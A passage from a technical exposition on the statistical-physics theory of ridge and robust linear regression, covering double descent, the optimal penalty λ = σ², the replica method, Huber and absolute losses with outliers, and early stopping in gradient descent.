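The same function also determines the distribution of the eigenvalues. If α is below 1, a fraction 1 − α of them are zero, one for each independent direction orthogonal to all the examples. The rest lie between a₋ = (1 − √α)² and a₊ = (1 + √α)², with density √((a₊ − a)(a − a₋))/(2πa). This is the Marchenko–Pastur law.

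### The unpenalised student

As λ goes to zero with α below 1, the zero eigenvalues each contribute 1/λ, and g approaches (1 − α)/λ + α/(1 − α). With α above 1 there are no zero eigenvalues, and g approaches 1/(α − 1). Substituting these gives

| | α < 1 | α > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R | α | 1 |
| Q | α + σ²α/(1 − α) | 1 + σ²/(α − 1) |
| E | 1 − α + σ²α/(1 − α) | σ²/(α − 1) |

Without noise, R = Q = α up to α = 1, because the n examples span an n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional weight space and the student's weight vector is the projection of the teacher's onto that subspace. Noise leaves R unchanged but adds a term to Q that diverges at α = 1.

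### Why the error peaks near α = 1

For σ² = 0.25, the error of the unpenalised student starts at 1 with no data and falls to 0.75 at α = 0.5. It then rises, reaching 1 again at α = 0.75 and growing without limit as α approaches 1. Past this peak, it falls below 1 only when α exceeds 1.25. For any σ² below 1, the error before the peak is lowest at α = 1 − σ, and the student does worse than one that always outputs zero when α is between 1 − σ² and 1 + σ². If σ² is 1 or more, the error never falls before the peak. Hastie and colleagues give equivalent thresholds in terms of d/n.

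The peak comes entirely from the student's squared length Q. The overlap R grows steadily until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At α = 0.9, R is 0.9 but Q is 3.15, over three times the teacher's squared length of 1.

The length grows because small eigenvalues amplify the noise. Without a penalty, the student's weight along a direction with eigenvalue a > 0 has noise of variance σ²/a. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is (1 − √α)², which is 0.086 at α = 0.5, 0.0026 at α = 0.9 and 0.17 at α = 2.

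A small eigenvalue means that some combination of the training inputs nearly cancels. At α = 0.9, one combination whose squared coefficients sum to 1 gives a vector of length only 0.05. The same combination of the labels contains noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5, because the noise is independent and does not cancel. Fitting the labels therefore requires a student weight of about 0.5/0.05 = 10 along the direction of this vector, where a typical teacher weight is 1. New inputs vary as much along this direction as along any other, so this weight adds a large error to the student's predictions.

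Well below α = 1, the inputs are nearly perpendicular and no combination of them comes close to cancelling. Hastie and colleagues explain that on this side of the peak, the more weights the student has for the same labels, the more it can spread the fit among them, and the shorter its weight vector becomes. Well above α = 1, the student has too many labels to fit all their noise, and much of that noise averages out.

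The peak comes from variance rather than bias. In the textbook definition, bias is the error of the average student over all training sets, and variance is the spread around that average. By symmetry the average student is Rw*, so the squared bias is (1 − R)² and the variance is Q − R². These are the same two terms as in the geometric picture, the shortfall along the teacher and the part at right angles to it. At α = 0.9 the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 2.34. Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, found the same for a two-layer linear network with random first-layer weights: small nonzero eigenvalues make the variance diverge, but the bias does not diverge. They point out that some earlier papers reported a diverging bias because they defined it differently. Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs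 fixed when they average, which makes the bias 1 − α = 0.1 and the variance 2.25, so the peak still comes from the variance under their definition.

When the double descent error is plotted against Q instead of α, it has no peak at any finite Q. Above α = 1, the curve is the straight line E = Q − 1. Below α = 1, it is U-shaped, starting from E = 1 at Q = 0 and approaching the same line as Q grows. Two students with the same Q can therefore have different errors. *The φ Curve* (2025) measures a model's capacity by the norm of its weights instead of their number, and derives formulas for the norm of the ridge student at finite sample sizes.

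One can also cross α = 1 by adding inputs to the student while n stays fixed, which is how people usually describe double descent in neural networks. If the teacher's total signal also stays fixed and the student sees all of it, a large model has no advantage. For σ² = 0.25, the error after the peak falls to 0.75 at d = 2n and then rises back towards 1, while the error is lowest at small d. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better, and describes the linear model as useful for isolating one mechanism behind the peak.

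A large model can have the lowest test error if its extra inputs reveal more of the rule. Hastie and colleagues study students that see only some of the teacher's inputs, with the rest acting as noise. If the student misses a share 1/(1 + d/n) of the signal and σ² = 0.25, their formula gives the lowest error at d ≈ 5.8n, far beyond the peak. But that error is 0.94, only slightly below the error of 1 for a student that always outputs zero.

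The single peak also depends on the inputs being homogeneous. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) describes inputs that produce several peaks because parts of X become singular at different sample ratios.

### The best penalty

A penalty stops the weights along the small eigenvalues from growing so large, but it also shrinks the part of the student that is correct. To find the best compromise, differentiate the error of one direction, (λ² + σ²a)/(a + λ)², with respect to λ. The result is

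2a(λ − σ²)/(a + λ)³.

This is negative for λ below σ² and positive above it, whatever the eigenvalue. So λ = σ² is the best penalty in every direction at once, and therefore at every sample ratio. (Directions with a = 0 contribute an error of 1 for any λ.)

Krogh and Hertz derived this result direction by direction in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. They had already found it for the eigenvalues of random inputs in their 1992 paper, and this derivation extended it to any set of eigenvalues. If the teacher's weights have a mean square other than 1, the best λ is σ² divided by that mean square. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) and Hastie and colleagues give a best penalty proportional to d/n. They use inputs of variance 1 and divide the squared error by n, so their λ is the one here divided by α, and the results agree.

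The formulas for Q and R give

Q − R = (σ² − λ)(g + λg′).

The second factor is the average of a/(a + λ)², which is positive. So Q is greater than R when the penalty is too small, less than R when it is too large, and equal to R only at λ = σ². This fits the earlier finding that a student with Q > R is too long. At the best penalty there is nothing left to gain by rescaling, and the error is simply

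E = 1 − R = σ²g.

There is a deeper reason for both results. Suppose that each of the teacher's weights comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the label noise is Gaussian. By Bayes' rule, the probability density for the teacher's weights to be w, given the training data, is proportional to

exp(−[Σ(y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖²]/(2σ²)).

The expression in square brackets is the ridge loss with λ = σ². The ridge student is therefore the most probable teacher. Since the distribution is Gaussian, its peak is also its mean, so the student is the average over all teachers compatible with the data, each weighted by its probability. As Mozeika, Sheikh and colleagues (2021), in *Exact results on high-dimensional linear regression via statistical physics*, note, this average has the smallest mean squared error of any estimate when the prior distribution and the noise are known.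 No other training method, linear or not, can do better on average over such teachers. (If one knew that most of the teacher's weights were zero, another method could.)

The same argument explains why Q = R. Given the data, the average of w* is w, so the average of w*·w is w·w. Dividing both by d gives R = Q. For Gaussian inputs, a fixed teacher with squared length d gives the same values as a random one.

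### What the penalty gains

The table shows the results for σ² = 0.25. The "rescaled" column gives 1 − R²/Q, the error of the unpenalised student after multiplying all its weights by the best single factor.

| α | R, no penalty | Q, no penalty | E, no penalty | E, rescaled | R = Q, λ = 0.25 | E, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.360 | 0.640 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 3.150 | 2.350 | 0.743 | 0.569 | 0.431 |
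| 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 | 0.610 | 0.390 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 3.500 | 2.500 | 0.714 | 0.645 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.250 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.825 | 0.175 |

With the best penalty, the peak disappears and more data always reduces the error. At α = 1, where the unpenalised error diverges, the penalised error is 0.390. In every row, the penalised student has a smaller overlap with the teacher than the unpenalised student but also a smaller error, because the penalty reduces the overlap slightly and the length by much more.

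Rescaling does nearly as well as ridge regression at α = 0.5 but much worse near α = 1. A single factor shrinks all directions equally, so a factor small enough to control the noisy directions shrinks the well-learned ones too much. Ridge regression shrinks each direction according to its eigenvalue. At α = 0.9 and λ = 0.25, it keeps about 1% of the teacher's weight along the direction with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue and 94% along the one with the largest.

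The penalty λ only needs to be roughly right. At α = 1, using half or twice the best value raises the error from 0.390 to only about 0.42. A penalty ten times too small gives 0.75, and one ten times too large gives 0.63.

Krogh and Hertz found a similar tolerance to the choice of λ in a nonlinear network. They trained one with about 8,400 weights on NetTalk, the task of pronouncing English words, using between 400 and 5,000 words. Weight decay with λ = 0.00008 clearly reduced the squared error on 1,000 other words and had a smaller effect on the share of wrong phonemes. Values of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave basically the same curves. Their theoretical argument for nonlinear networks relies on a linear approximation near the solution, so it strictly covers only small errors in the labels.

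### Choosing λ when the noise is unknown

In practice σ² is usually unknown, and the training error underestimates it. For the unpenalised student with α above 1, Mozeika and colleagues show that the training error averages σ²(1 − 1/α), which is half the noise variance at α = 2. Dividing the training error by 1 − 1/α corrects the estimate. Below α = 1 the training error is zero, so it can't be used to estimate σ².

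Leave-one-out cross-validation works on both sides. One trains the student on all the examples except one, measures its error on that example, and repeats this for every example. It isn't necessary to train n students, because the identity in Sollich's derivation relates each left-out error to the error that the student makes when it does train on the example. In the high-dimensional limit, the left-out error is larger by a factor of 1 + g. Squaring and averaging gives

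E + σ² = (1 + g)² × training error.

The right-hand side can be computed from the training data alone. With α = 0.5, σ² = 0.25 and λ = 0.25, the training error is only 0.070, but multiplying it by (1 + g)², which is 12.7, gives 0.89, the correct error on new noisy labels. Hastie and colleagues proved that, in the limit, choosing λ to minimise the leave-one-out error gives the same test error as the best λ, provided the search range excludes zero and contains the best λ.

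### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The derivation of g barely relies on the inputs being Gaussian. The average of xᵀM⁻¹x depends only on the inputs' variances and correlations. If the components are independent, the fluctuations of xᵀM⁻¹x also depend on their fourth moments, the averages of xᵢ⁴. These fluctuations still vanish when d is large, provided the fourth moments are finite and scale normally. It is harder to show that a particular teacher has no special relation to the eigenvectors, because non-Gaussian inputs have preferred directions.

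Hastie and colleagues proved that the formulas hold anyway. They assumed that the input components are independent and identically distributed, with slightly more than four finite moments. The proof in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* required twelve. For almost every sequence of growing training sets, the noise-averaged error converges to the formulas above, for every teacher of the given length. They also obtained the limit of Q. A teacher that uses a single input is therefore as easy to learn as one that uses them all, even with inputs of ±1/√d.

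They also bound the approximation error at finite sizes, including for correlated inputs. With a fixed penalty, the true test error typically lies within about 1/√n of the prediction, which is nearly the best possible rate. Without a penalty, their bound shrinks only as n^(−1/7), though they expect the true rate is 1/√n too.

A further test generates several hundred inputs by passing 100 Gaussian variables through a layer of random weights and a nonlinear function, so the inputs are far from independent. But if the function has no constant or linear part, the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, and the limiting test error for a randomly chosen teacher is the same as for independent inputs.

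Work in 2026 extended the range of inputs further. Yaakoubi and colleagues derive the match with Gaussian inputs that they saw in their ridge simulations. Their derivation allows an input's components to be dependent as long as smooth functions of the input don't fluctuate too much, but it assumes a comparison principle that they conjecture and do not prove. *Lasso Universality Under Linearly Dependent Covariates in the Sparse Regime* (2026) lists proofs for several kinds of dependent inputs, including one for ridge regression when the inputs are linear combinations of independent variables, and describes these as initial results.

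### Rare training sets with very large errors

The formulas give the test error for a typical training set. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, studied how often the error is much larger and found that the ridge penalty greatly affects how often this happens.

Without a penalty, a single eigenvalue close to zero is enough to make the error huge. For fixed n and d, the probability that the error exceeds a large value t falls roughly as t^(−(|n − d| + 1)/2). Doubling t therefore divides this probability by about 45 when n and d differ by 10, but only by about 2 when they differ by 1. When they differ by 1, the average error over training sets is infinite, even though almost every training set has a finite error.

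When n and d grow together, the probability that the unpenalised error exceeds its limit by any fixed amount falls roughly as n^(−|n − d|/2). With a fixed penalty, it falls at least as fast as exp(−cn²) for some constant c, because many eigenvalues have to shift together. Zhu and Lu prove this for Gaussian inputs and for other continuous inputs with light tails, but not for discrete ones such as ±1/√d. They also show that with fewer examples than inputs, any linear method that fits every label exactly has a similarly heavy tail to the shortest student.

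The difference matters when n and d differ by only a few, but it matters little in practice far from α = 1. For 200 examples and 100 inputs, n^(−|n − d|/2) is about 10^(−115), so nobody will ever encounter such a training set. With λ = σ² the problem cannot arise, because each direction contributes σ²/(a + σ²), which is at most 1, to the error. So for any training inputs, the error averaged over the noise and over random teachers is no worse than that of a student that always outputs zero.

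## Computing R and Q with the replica method

The replica method derives R and Q from the training loss without a formula for the student's weights. This makes it useful for losses such as the absolute error, where no such formula exists. For ridge regression, it takes more work than the eigenvalue calculation and gives the same answer, so the ridge case is a good place to learn the method.

### A probability distribution over students

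Write half the ridge loss as

L(w) = ½[Σ(y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²].

The factor of ½ leaves the best student unchanged and simplifies what follows. Instead of looking for the minimum of L directly, give every possible student a probability density

P(w) = exp(−βL(w))/Z, where Z = ∫exp(−βL(w)) dw.

This is the Gibbs distribution, which physicists use for systems in contact with a heat bath, and β is the inverse of the temperature. At small β the training data have little effect on the distribution, and as β grows it narrows around the student with the lowest loss. Bös calls the limit of infinite β "exhaustive training" because the student trains until it reaches the absolute minimum of the loss. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) credits Gardner with treating the weights as the changing variables of a physical system. The training examples then correspond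 to the fixed impurities in a disordered magnet.

The free energy per weight is f = −⟨ln Z⟩/(βd), where the average is over training sets. We can get R and Q from it because Z sums the contributions of all students. If we group the students by their overlaps, each group's contribution is exponential in d, so when d is large one group outweighs all the others, and its overlaps are R and Q.

The quantity to average is ln Z, not Z. If Z is 1 for half of the training sets and 100 for the other half, the average of ln Z is 2.30, but the logarithm of the average of Z is 3.92, because the larger value dominates. In a real calculation, Z varies between training sets by factors exponential in d, so a few very unusual training sets can determine its average, but (ln Z)/d is self-averaging.

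Logarithms are hard to average, but powers are easier. For small r, Zʳ = exp(r ln Z) is close to 1 + r ln Z, which gives

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zʳ⟩ − 1)/r as r → 0.

In the example, the right-hand side is 2.92 at r = 0.1, 2.36 at r = 0.01 and 2.31 at r = 0.001. If r is a whole number, Zʳ is an integral over r students, called replicas, which all have the same training set. We calculate ⟨Zʳ⟩ for whole-number r, get a formula in r, and then let r go to zero in that formula.

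### Averaging over the examples

For r replicas with weights w₁, …, w_r, the examples enter Zʳ through

exp(−(β/2) Σₐ Σ(y − wₐ·x)²),

where the outer sum runs over replicas and the inner one over examples. The examples are independent, so the average over training sets is a product of n identical factors. Each factor is an average over one example:

⟨exp(−(β/2) Σₐ (y − ŷₐ)²)⟩.

The weights are fixed in this step, so for Gaussian inputs the outputs y*, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_r are jointly Gaussian. The factor therefore depends only on the replicas' overlaps with the teacher, Rₐ = w*·wₐ/d, and with one another, Q_ab = wₐ·w_b/d. The replicas are independent for a given training set, but averaging over training sets couples them because they share the same examples.

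The integral over weights becomes an integral over overlaps, which requires knowing how many weight vectors have each set of overlaps. With one replica, the vectors with a given R and Q form a sphere of radius √(d(Q − R²)) around the point Rw*, and its area scales as (Q − R²)^(d/2) when d is large. With r replicas, the determinant of the matrix with entries Q_ab − RₐR_b replaces Q − R².

### Replica symmetry, and the difference between Q₀ and Q

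There are still r overlaps with the teacher and r(r + 1)/2 overlaps among replicas. Replica symmetry is the assumption that all replicas are equivalent, which leaves three numbers:

- R, the overlap of any replica with the teacher,
- Q₀, the squared length of any replica divided by d,
- Q, the overlap of any two different replicas.

For ridge regression, L is quadratic in w, so the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian centred on the ridge student, with covariance matrix (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹/β. A sampled student is the ridge student plus a random deviation. The deviations of two samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the ridge student, so the samples' overlap Q is the squared length of the ridge student, as in the earlier sections. The squared length of a single sample is Q₀ = Q + g/β, where g/β is the squared length of its deviation and g is the response function from the eigenvalue calculation.

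For example, with α = 2, σ² = 0.25, no penalty and β = 10, Q is 1.25 and Q₀ is 1.35. The ridge student has a test error of 0.25, and a sampled student has a test error of 1 + Q₀ − 2R = 0.35. As β grows, the difference between Q₀ and Q goes to zero, but β(Q₀ − Q) stays finite.

Under replica symmetry, the error of replica a on a training label is

y − ŷₐ = √(1 + σ² + Q − 2R) u + √(Q₀ − Q) tₐ,

where u and all the tₐ are independent standard normal numbers. The u term is common to all replicas, and each replica has its own tₐ. Averaging over tₐ for one replica gives

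[1 + β(Q₀ − Q)]^(−1/2) × exp(−(β/2)(1 + σ² + Q − 2R)u²/[1 + β(Q₀ − Q)]).

The r replicas contribute the r-th power of this expression. For small r, the logarithm of the average over u is r times the average of the logarithm, and u² averages 1. The determinant simplifies in a similar way. Collecting everything and dropping a constant gives

−βf = ½(Q − R²)/(Q₀ − Q) + ½ ln(Q₀ − Q)
 − (α/2) ln[1 + β(Q₀ − Q)] − (αβ/2)(1 + σ² + Q − 2R)/[1 + β(Q₀ − Q)]
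 − βλQ₀/2.

The first line comes from the volume of weight space, the second from the examples and the third from the penalty. Pezeshki and colleagues take this free energy from a 1998 paper by Bös. Their printed formula omits the penalty term, but their solution includes the effect of λ.

### The stationary point

The exponent in the integral over overlaps is proportional to d, so when d is large only its stationary point matters. We look for a stationary point rather than a maximum because the number of pairs of replicas, r(r − 1)/2, becomes negative when r falls below 1, which turns the maximum over Q into a minimum.

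Write x for β(Q₀ − Q) and a for 1 + 1/x. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives −R/(Q₀ − Q) + αβ/(1 + x) = 0, or

R = α/a.

In the derivative with respect to Q, the terms from the two logarithms cancel against parts of the other terms, leaving

Q − R² = (α/a²)(1 + σ² + Q − 2R).

The derivative with respect to Q₀ simplifies with the help of this second equation to

1/x − α/(1 + x) = λ.

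This last equation matches the one Sollich's method gave for the response function g, with x in place of g. So x = g and a = 1 + 1/g. Then R = αg/(1 + g) = 1 − λg, as before.

Q agrees too. Since E = (1 − R)² + (Q − R²), the second condition is equivalent to

E(1 − α/a²) = λ²g² + σ²α/a².

Differentiating the equation for g with respect to λ gives g′ = −g²/(1 − α/a²), and substituting this into the result recovers the earlier formula, E = σ²g + λ(σ² − λ)g′.

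We can check this with α = 2 and σ² = 0.25, letting λ go to zero. The equation for g becomes 1/g = 2/(1 + g), so g = 1 and a = 2. The first condition gives R = 1. The second becomes Q − 1 = ½(Q − 0.75), so Q = 1.25 and E = 0.25, as before. With a penalty, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.25 give a = 1.390 and R = Q = 0.360, which also match the earlier values.

β has disappeared from these equations. For the squared loss, R and Q are the same at every temperature, and letting β go to infinity only removes the gap between Q₀ and Q. One finite value of β is still interesting. If λ = σ² and β = 1/σ², the Gibbs distribution is the Bayesian distribution over teachers given the training data. Then Q₀ = Q + σ²g = (1 − E) + E = 1, so a sampled student is exactly as long as the teacher. This makes sense, because a random draw from that distribution should have the same statistics as the true teacher.

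### Which steps lack a proof

The calculation finds ⟨Zʳ⟩ at r = 1, 2, 3, … and then uses the formula near r = 0. Values at whole numbers do not determine a function between them. For example, adding sin(πr) to ⟨Zʳ⟩ would change the limit as r → 0 by π without changing any value at whole numbers. The calculation also lets d go to infinity before r goes to zero, although the definition of the free energy requires the opposite order.

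Coolen, Sheikh and colleagues (2020) note in *Replica analysis of overfitting in generalized linear regression models* that the replica method is not always provably exact. When its predictions fail in applications, they think the most likely cause is broken replica symmetry rather than the step from whole numbers to r = 0.

Replica symmetry breaks when the loss has many separate low-lying valleys. Two replicas in the same valley then have a larger overlap than two in different valleys, so a single Q cannot describe both cases. A convex loss has no separate valleys. With a ridge penalty it has exactly one minimum, and at large β all replicas concentrate around it. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) states a theorem that, for a strongly convex loss plus penalty, the replica equations also have a single solution.

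For losses that are not convex, physicists test the symmetry assumption with the replicon condition, which holds when the symmetric solution is stable against small differences between replicas. For ridge regression the condition reduces to α/a² < 1, which is always true when λ is positive. Without a penalty, α/a² reaches 1 only at α = 1, where the test error diverges.

Mathematicians have proved many replica formulas by other methods. One method, based on Gaussian comparison inequalities, rewrites the minimisation over w so that the random matrix X appears only in a product uᵀXw, where u is a second vector to maximise over. A theorem published by Yehoram Gordon in 1988 relates this problem to a simpler one with two random vectors in place of the matrix. Solving the simpler problem gives a lower bound on the minimum loss, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed that the bound is tight for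 convex problems. The simpler problem depends on w through only a few overlaps, so it leads to the same equations as the replica method.

The other main route is approximate message passing, an algorithm that updates the student repeatedly. Each update includes a correction for having used the same examples in earlier updates. With this correction, the student's deviation from the teacher stays Gaussian, and R and Q follow an exact recursion when d is large. If the algorithm converges to the minimum of the loss, the recursion's fixed point gives R and Q at that minimum. For general convex losses without a penalty, El Karoui and colleagues found the error by a non-rigorous argument in 2013, and David Donoho and Andrea Montanari proved it with message passing in 2016 (recounted in Zhou, Venkataramanan and Zou, 2026, *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity*).

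Both routes originally relied heavily on convexity. *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) combines them to cover non-convex losses. The comparison inequality gives a lower bound on the training loss whether or not the loss is convex, and message passing then constructs a student that reaches this bound. The second step requires some smoothness conditions and the replicon condition, under which physicists had expected the replica-symmetric formula to be right. The message-passing algorithm starts from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random noise, so it can be used in the proof but not to train a real student. The theorem describes the student with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent may not find when the loss is non-convex.

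### Losses with no formula for the student

With the absolute loss |y − ŷ|, the student's weights are no longer a linear function of the labels, and the eigenvalues of XᵀX do not determine the student. In the replica calculation, only the terms that come from the examples change.

Let the loss on one example be ℓ(y − ŷ), and add the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². As β goes to infinity, Q₀ − Q shrinks like g/β, and the average over tₐ becomes a minimisation. Suppose that a student who has not seen an example makes the error u = y − ŷ on it. After training on the example as well, its error is the value of z that minimises

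ℓ(z) + (z − u)²/(2g).

The first term is smaller when the student fits the label better, and the second is the increase in training loss and penalty from changing the student's output. A larger g makes the output easier to change. For ℓ(z) = z²/2, the solution is z = u/(1 + g), and the same factor 1/(1 + g) appears in leave-one-out cross-validation.

Define ψ(u) = (u − z)/g, which measures how strongly the example pulls on the student. For labels y = y* + ε, the three conditions are

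- 1/g = λ + α⟨ψ′(u)⟩,
- R = αg⟨ψ′(u)⟩,
- Q − R² = αg²⟨ψ(u)²⟩.

The averages are over u, which is the label noise plus an independent Gaussian variable with variance E. For the squared loss, ψ(u) = u/(1 + g), and these equations reduce to the ridge ones. The ridge equation for g can be solved on its own, but in general all three equations must be solved together because the distribution of u depends on E.

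Peter Huber's 1964 loss is a compromise between squared and absolute error. It equals z²/2 for |z| up to a threshold c, and c|z| − c²/2 for larger errors. Its ψ is u/(1 + g), cut off at c and −c, which limits the influence of any single label to at most c in size. For the absolute loss, ψ is u/g, cut off at 1 and −1.

With the absolute loss and no penalty, the first condition sets the share of examples with |u| below g to 1/α. These are the examples with z = 0, so the student fits exactly n/α = d labels and misses the rest. Geometry gives the same count, since d labels are enough to fix d weights.

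### Outlying labels

Robust losses are meant for data in which some labels are badly wrong. *Asymptotic Characterisation of the Performance of Robust Linear Regression* (Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) derives the equations for this case. In the simplest version of the model, a share p of the labels are pure noise of variance s², independent of the teacher, and the rest are y* + ε as usual.

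For an ordinary example, u has variance E + σ². For an outlier, the student's whole output is an error, so u has variance Q + s². Let P_in and P_out be the probabilities that |u| is below c(1 + g), the range in which Huber's loss acts like the squared loss. For a Gaussian u of variance v, this probability is

P = erf(c(1 + g)/√(2v)),

where erf is the error function. The conditions for Huber's loss become

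- 1/g = λ + α[(1 − p)P_in + pP_out]/(1 + g),
- R = αg(1 − p)P_in/(1 + g),
- Q − R² = αg²[(1 − p)⟨ψ²⟩_in + p⟨ψ²⟩_out].

Outliers appear in the first condition but not in the second, since their labels contain no information about the teacher. With k = c(1 + g)/√v, the remaining averages are

⟨ψ²⟩ = v[P − k√(2/π) exp(−k²/2)]/(1 + g)² + c²(1 − P).

For the absolute loss, replace 1 + g by g and c by 1 throughout. Vilucchio and colleagues solve the equations by starting from a guess and updating it repeatedly, moving only part of the way each time so that the values settle. (Their appendix prints the cut-off values of ψ with the signs reversed, but this doesn't affect the final equations.)

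The table gives solutions for α = 2, σ² = 0.25 and 10% outliers with variance 25. The penalties in the fifth column are close to the best for each loss. The last row gives the solution with the outliers deleted, which leaves α = 1.8.

| Training loss | R, no penalty | Q, no penalty | E, no penalty | Penalty λ | E, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.900 | 3.63 | 2.83 | 3 | 0.68 |
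| Huber, c = 0.5 | 0.974 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| Absolute | 0.978 | 1.62 | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Squared, outliers deleted | 1 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Without outliers the squared loss would give E = 0.25, so the outliers, a tenth of the labels, raise its error elevenfold. Most of the increase comes from Q, as at the double descent peak. A strong penalty reverses much of this increase, but also shrinks the student so much that R falls to 0.32. Huber's loss does better because it limits the influence of the outliers while treating most ordinary examples as the squared loss does. In the unpenalised Huber solution, 86% of ordinary examples fall in the quadratic range, compared with only 21% of outliers.

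With unlimited data, all three losses give a student that points in the teacher's direction but is too short. The outliers' labels are unrelated to the input, so they pull the student's output toward zero. In the example above, as α grows, R tends to 0.9 and E to 0.01 with the squared loss, while R tends to 0.987 and E to 0.0002 with Huber's loss. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that no non-negative penalty can correct this, because a penalty shortens the student further. The same holds if the outliers' labels contain a weakened copy of the teacher's output. If the copy is stronger than the original, the student is too long and a penalty can correct it.

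Rescaling the student would also correct its length, but the scaling factor has to be chosen on clean data. On validation data with the same 10% of outliers, the student that best predicts the labels is 0.9w*, so choosing the factor on this data would make the student too short to recover the teacher.

Huber's loss does not always improve on the squared loss. Vilucchio and colleagues also measured the error on new labels that included outliers, and tuned both the penalty and the threshold to minimise it. With ten times as many examples as inputs, 30% outliers and σ² = 1, the best threshold was infinite whenever the outliers were less noisy than the ordinary labels. An infinite threshold turns Huber's loss into the squared loss. Huber's loss had the largest advantage when the outliers were very noisy and made up an intermediate share of the data. Their simulations used 200 inputs and averaged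 over 1,000 training sets.

### Non-convex losses and uneven noise

With Huber's loss, a distant outlier still pulls on the fit with strength c. John Tukey's biweight loss levels off at large errors, so very distant labels have no pull, but this makes the loss non-convex. Vilucchio and colleagues applied their 2025 theorem to it after adding a small term that makes the loss rise again at very large errors. In their example with outliers, the best-tuned Tukey loss had a lower estimation error than the best-tuned Huber, squared or Cauchy loss (also non-convex). Simulations agreed well with the predictions.

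The same paper studies negative penalties, which could in principle lengthen a student that is too short. With Huber's loss, any negative λ makes the total loss fall without limit as the weight vector grows very long. But if λ is only slightly negative, a local minimum remains at a finite length, behind a barrier. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, gradient descent settled in this minimum when it started from small weights and diverged when it started from large ones.

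Zhou and colleagues allow the size of the noise to depend on the input through a second weighted sum, γ·x. Finding R and Q then requires another order parameter, because the Huber student can drift along γ as well as towards the teacher. This happens when the noise is skewed, because cutting off large errors then removes more from one side than from the other. The resulting bias is larger for noisier inputs, and the student fits it as part of the rule. In their simulation with 500 inputs, 4,000 examples and skewed noise, individual weights were visibly displaced by the predicted amounts. Symmetric noise causes no drift, and neither does the squared loss.

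Their proof uses message passing and covers regression without a penalty when α is above 1. Because Huber's loss is linear at large errors, the proof also needs an extra condition on how the training loss behaves near the solution. They support this condition with a heuristic argument. For the squared loss with constant noise, their equations give the same g and E as the eigenvalue and replica calculations.

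## Following R and Q during training

The values of R and Q so far are for a student that has finished training. Both change during training, and the test error may be lower partway through than at the end. For uncorrelated inputs, we can follow R and Q exactly for gradient descent on a fixed data set and for a single pass over fresh examples.

### Gradient descent on a fixed data set

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Take the loss ½Σ(y − w·x)², with no penalty, and let the steps be very small. If t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the weights obey

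dw/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xw).

The eigenvectors of XᵀX split this into d independent equations. With w*_v and ξ as in the ridge solution, the weight along a direction with eigenvalue a obeys

dw_v/dt = a(w*_v + ξ/√a − w_v).

Starting from zero, the solution is

w_v(t) = [1 − exp(−at)](w*_v + ξ/√a).

The factor in square brackets is the fraction of the direction that the student has learned by time t. In ridge regression, a/(a + λ) plays the same role. Averaging over the noise and the eigenvalues gives

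- R(t) = average of 1 − exp(−at),
- Q(t) = average of [1 − exp(−at)]²(1 + σ²/a),
- E(t) = average of exp(−2at) + σ²[1 − exp(−at)]²/a.

In directions with a = 0, the noise terms are zero. Krogh and Hertz derived the noise-free part of E(t) in 1990. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2020), Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky compared the full formula with simulations and found excellent agreement. The simulations used 300 inputs, σ² = 0.2, and sample ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2.

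### Overfitting in time

The first term of E(t) comes from the part of the teacher the student has not yet learned, and it falls throughout training. The second comes from the noise the student has fitted, and it grows throughout training. At the start, the first term falls in proportion to t while the second grows as t², so a little training always lowers E(t). Later, the second term can grow faster than the first falls, which raises E(t), as happens in all three rows of this table for σ² = 0.25.

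| α | E at t = 1 | Lowest E | Time of lowest E | E at t = 10 | E at t = 100 | Final E | E, ridge with λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.674 | 0.645 | 2.3 | 0.708 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 2.5 | 0.531 | 1.570 | infinite | 0.390 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.182 | 2.1 | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.175 |

The training error does not reveal this rise in test error. At α = 1, the training error is 0.087 when the test error is lowest. By t = 100, it has fallen to 0.010, while the test error has almost quadrupled.

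Small eigenvalues cause most of the increase in test error, as they do at the double descent peak, but the noise along a direction with eigenvalue a takes a time of about 1/a to build up. Stopping early therefore leaves out the noisiest directions. In each row of the table, the error falls once and then rises. It can fall a second time, which is double descent over training time, only if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

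### Slow training near α = 1

The smallest nonzero eigenvalue, (1 − √α)², determines how long training takes. Its inverse, which Krogh and Hertz call the relaxation time, is 12 at α = 0.5, 380 at α = 0.9 and 6 at α = 2. The relaxation time diverges at α = 1, which they compare to the slowing down of physical systems near a phase transition.

At α = 1 exactly, there is no smallest eigenvalue to set a time scale, because the density of eigenvalues near zero grows as 1/(π√a). Without noise, integrating exp(−2at) over this density gives

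E(t) ≈ 1/√(2πt)

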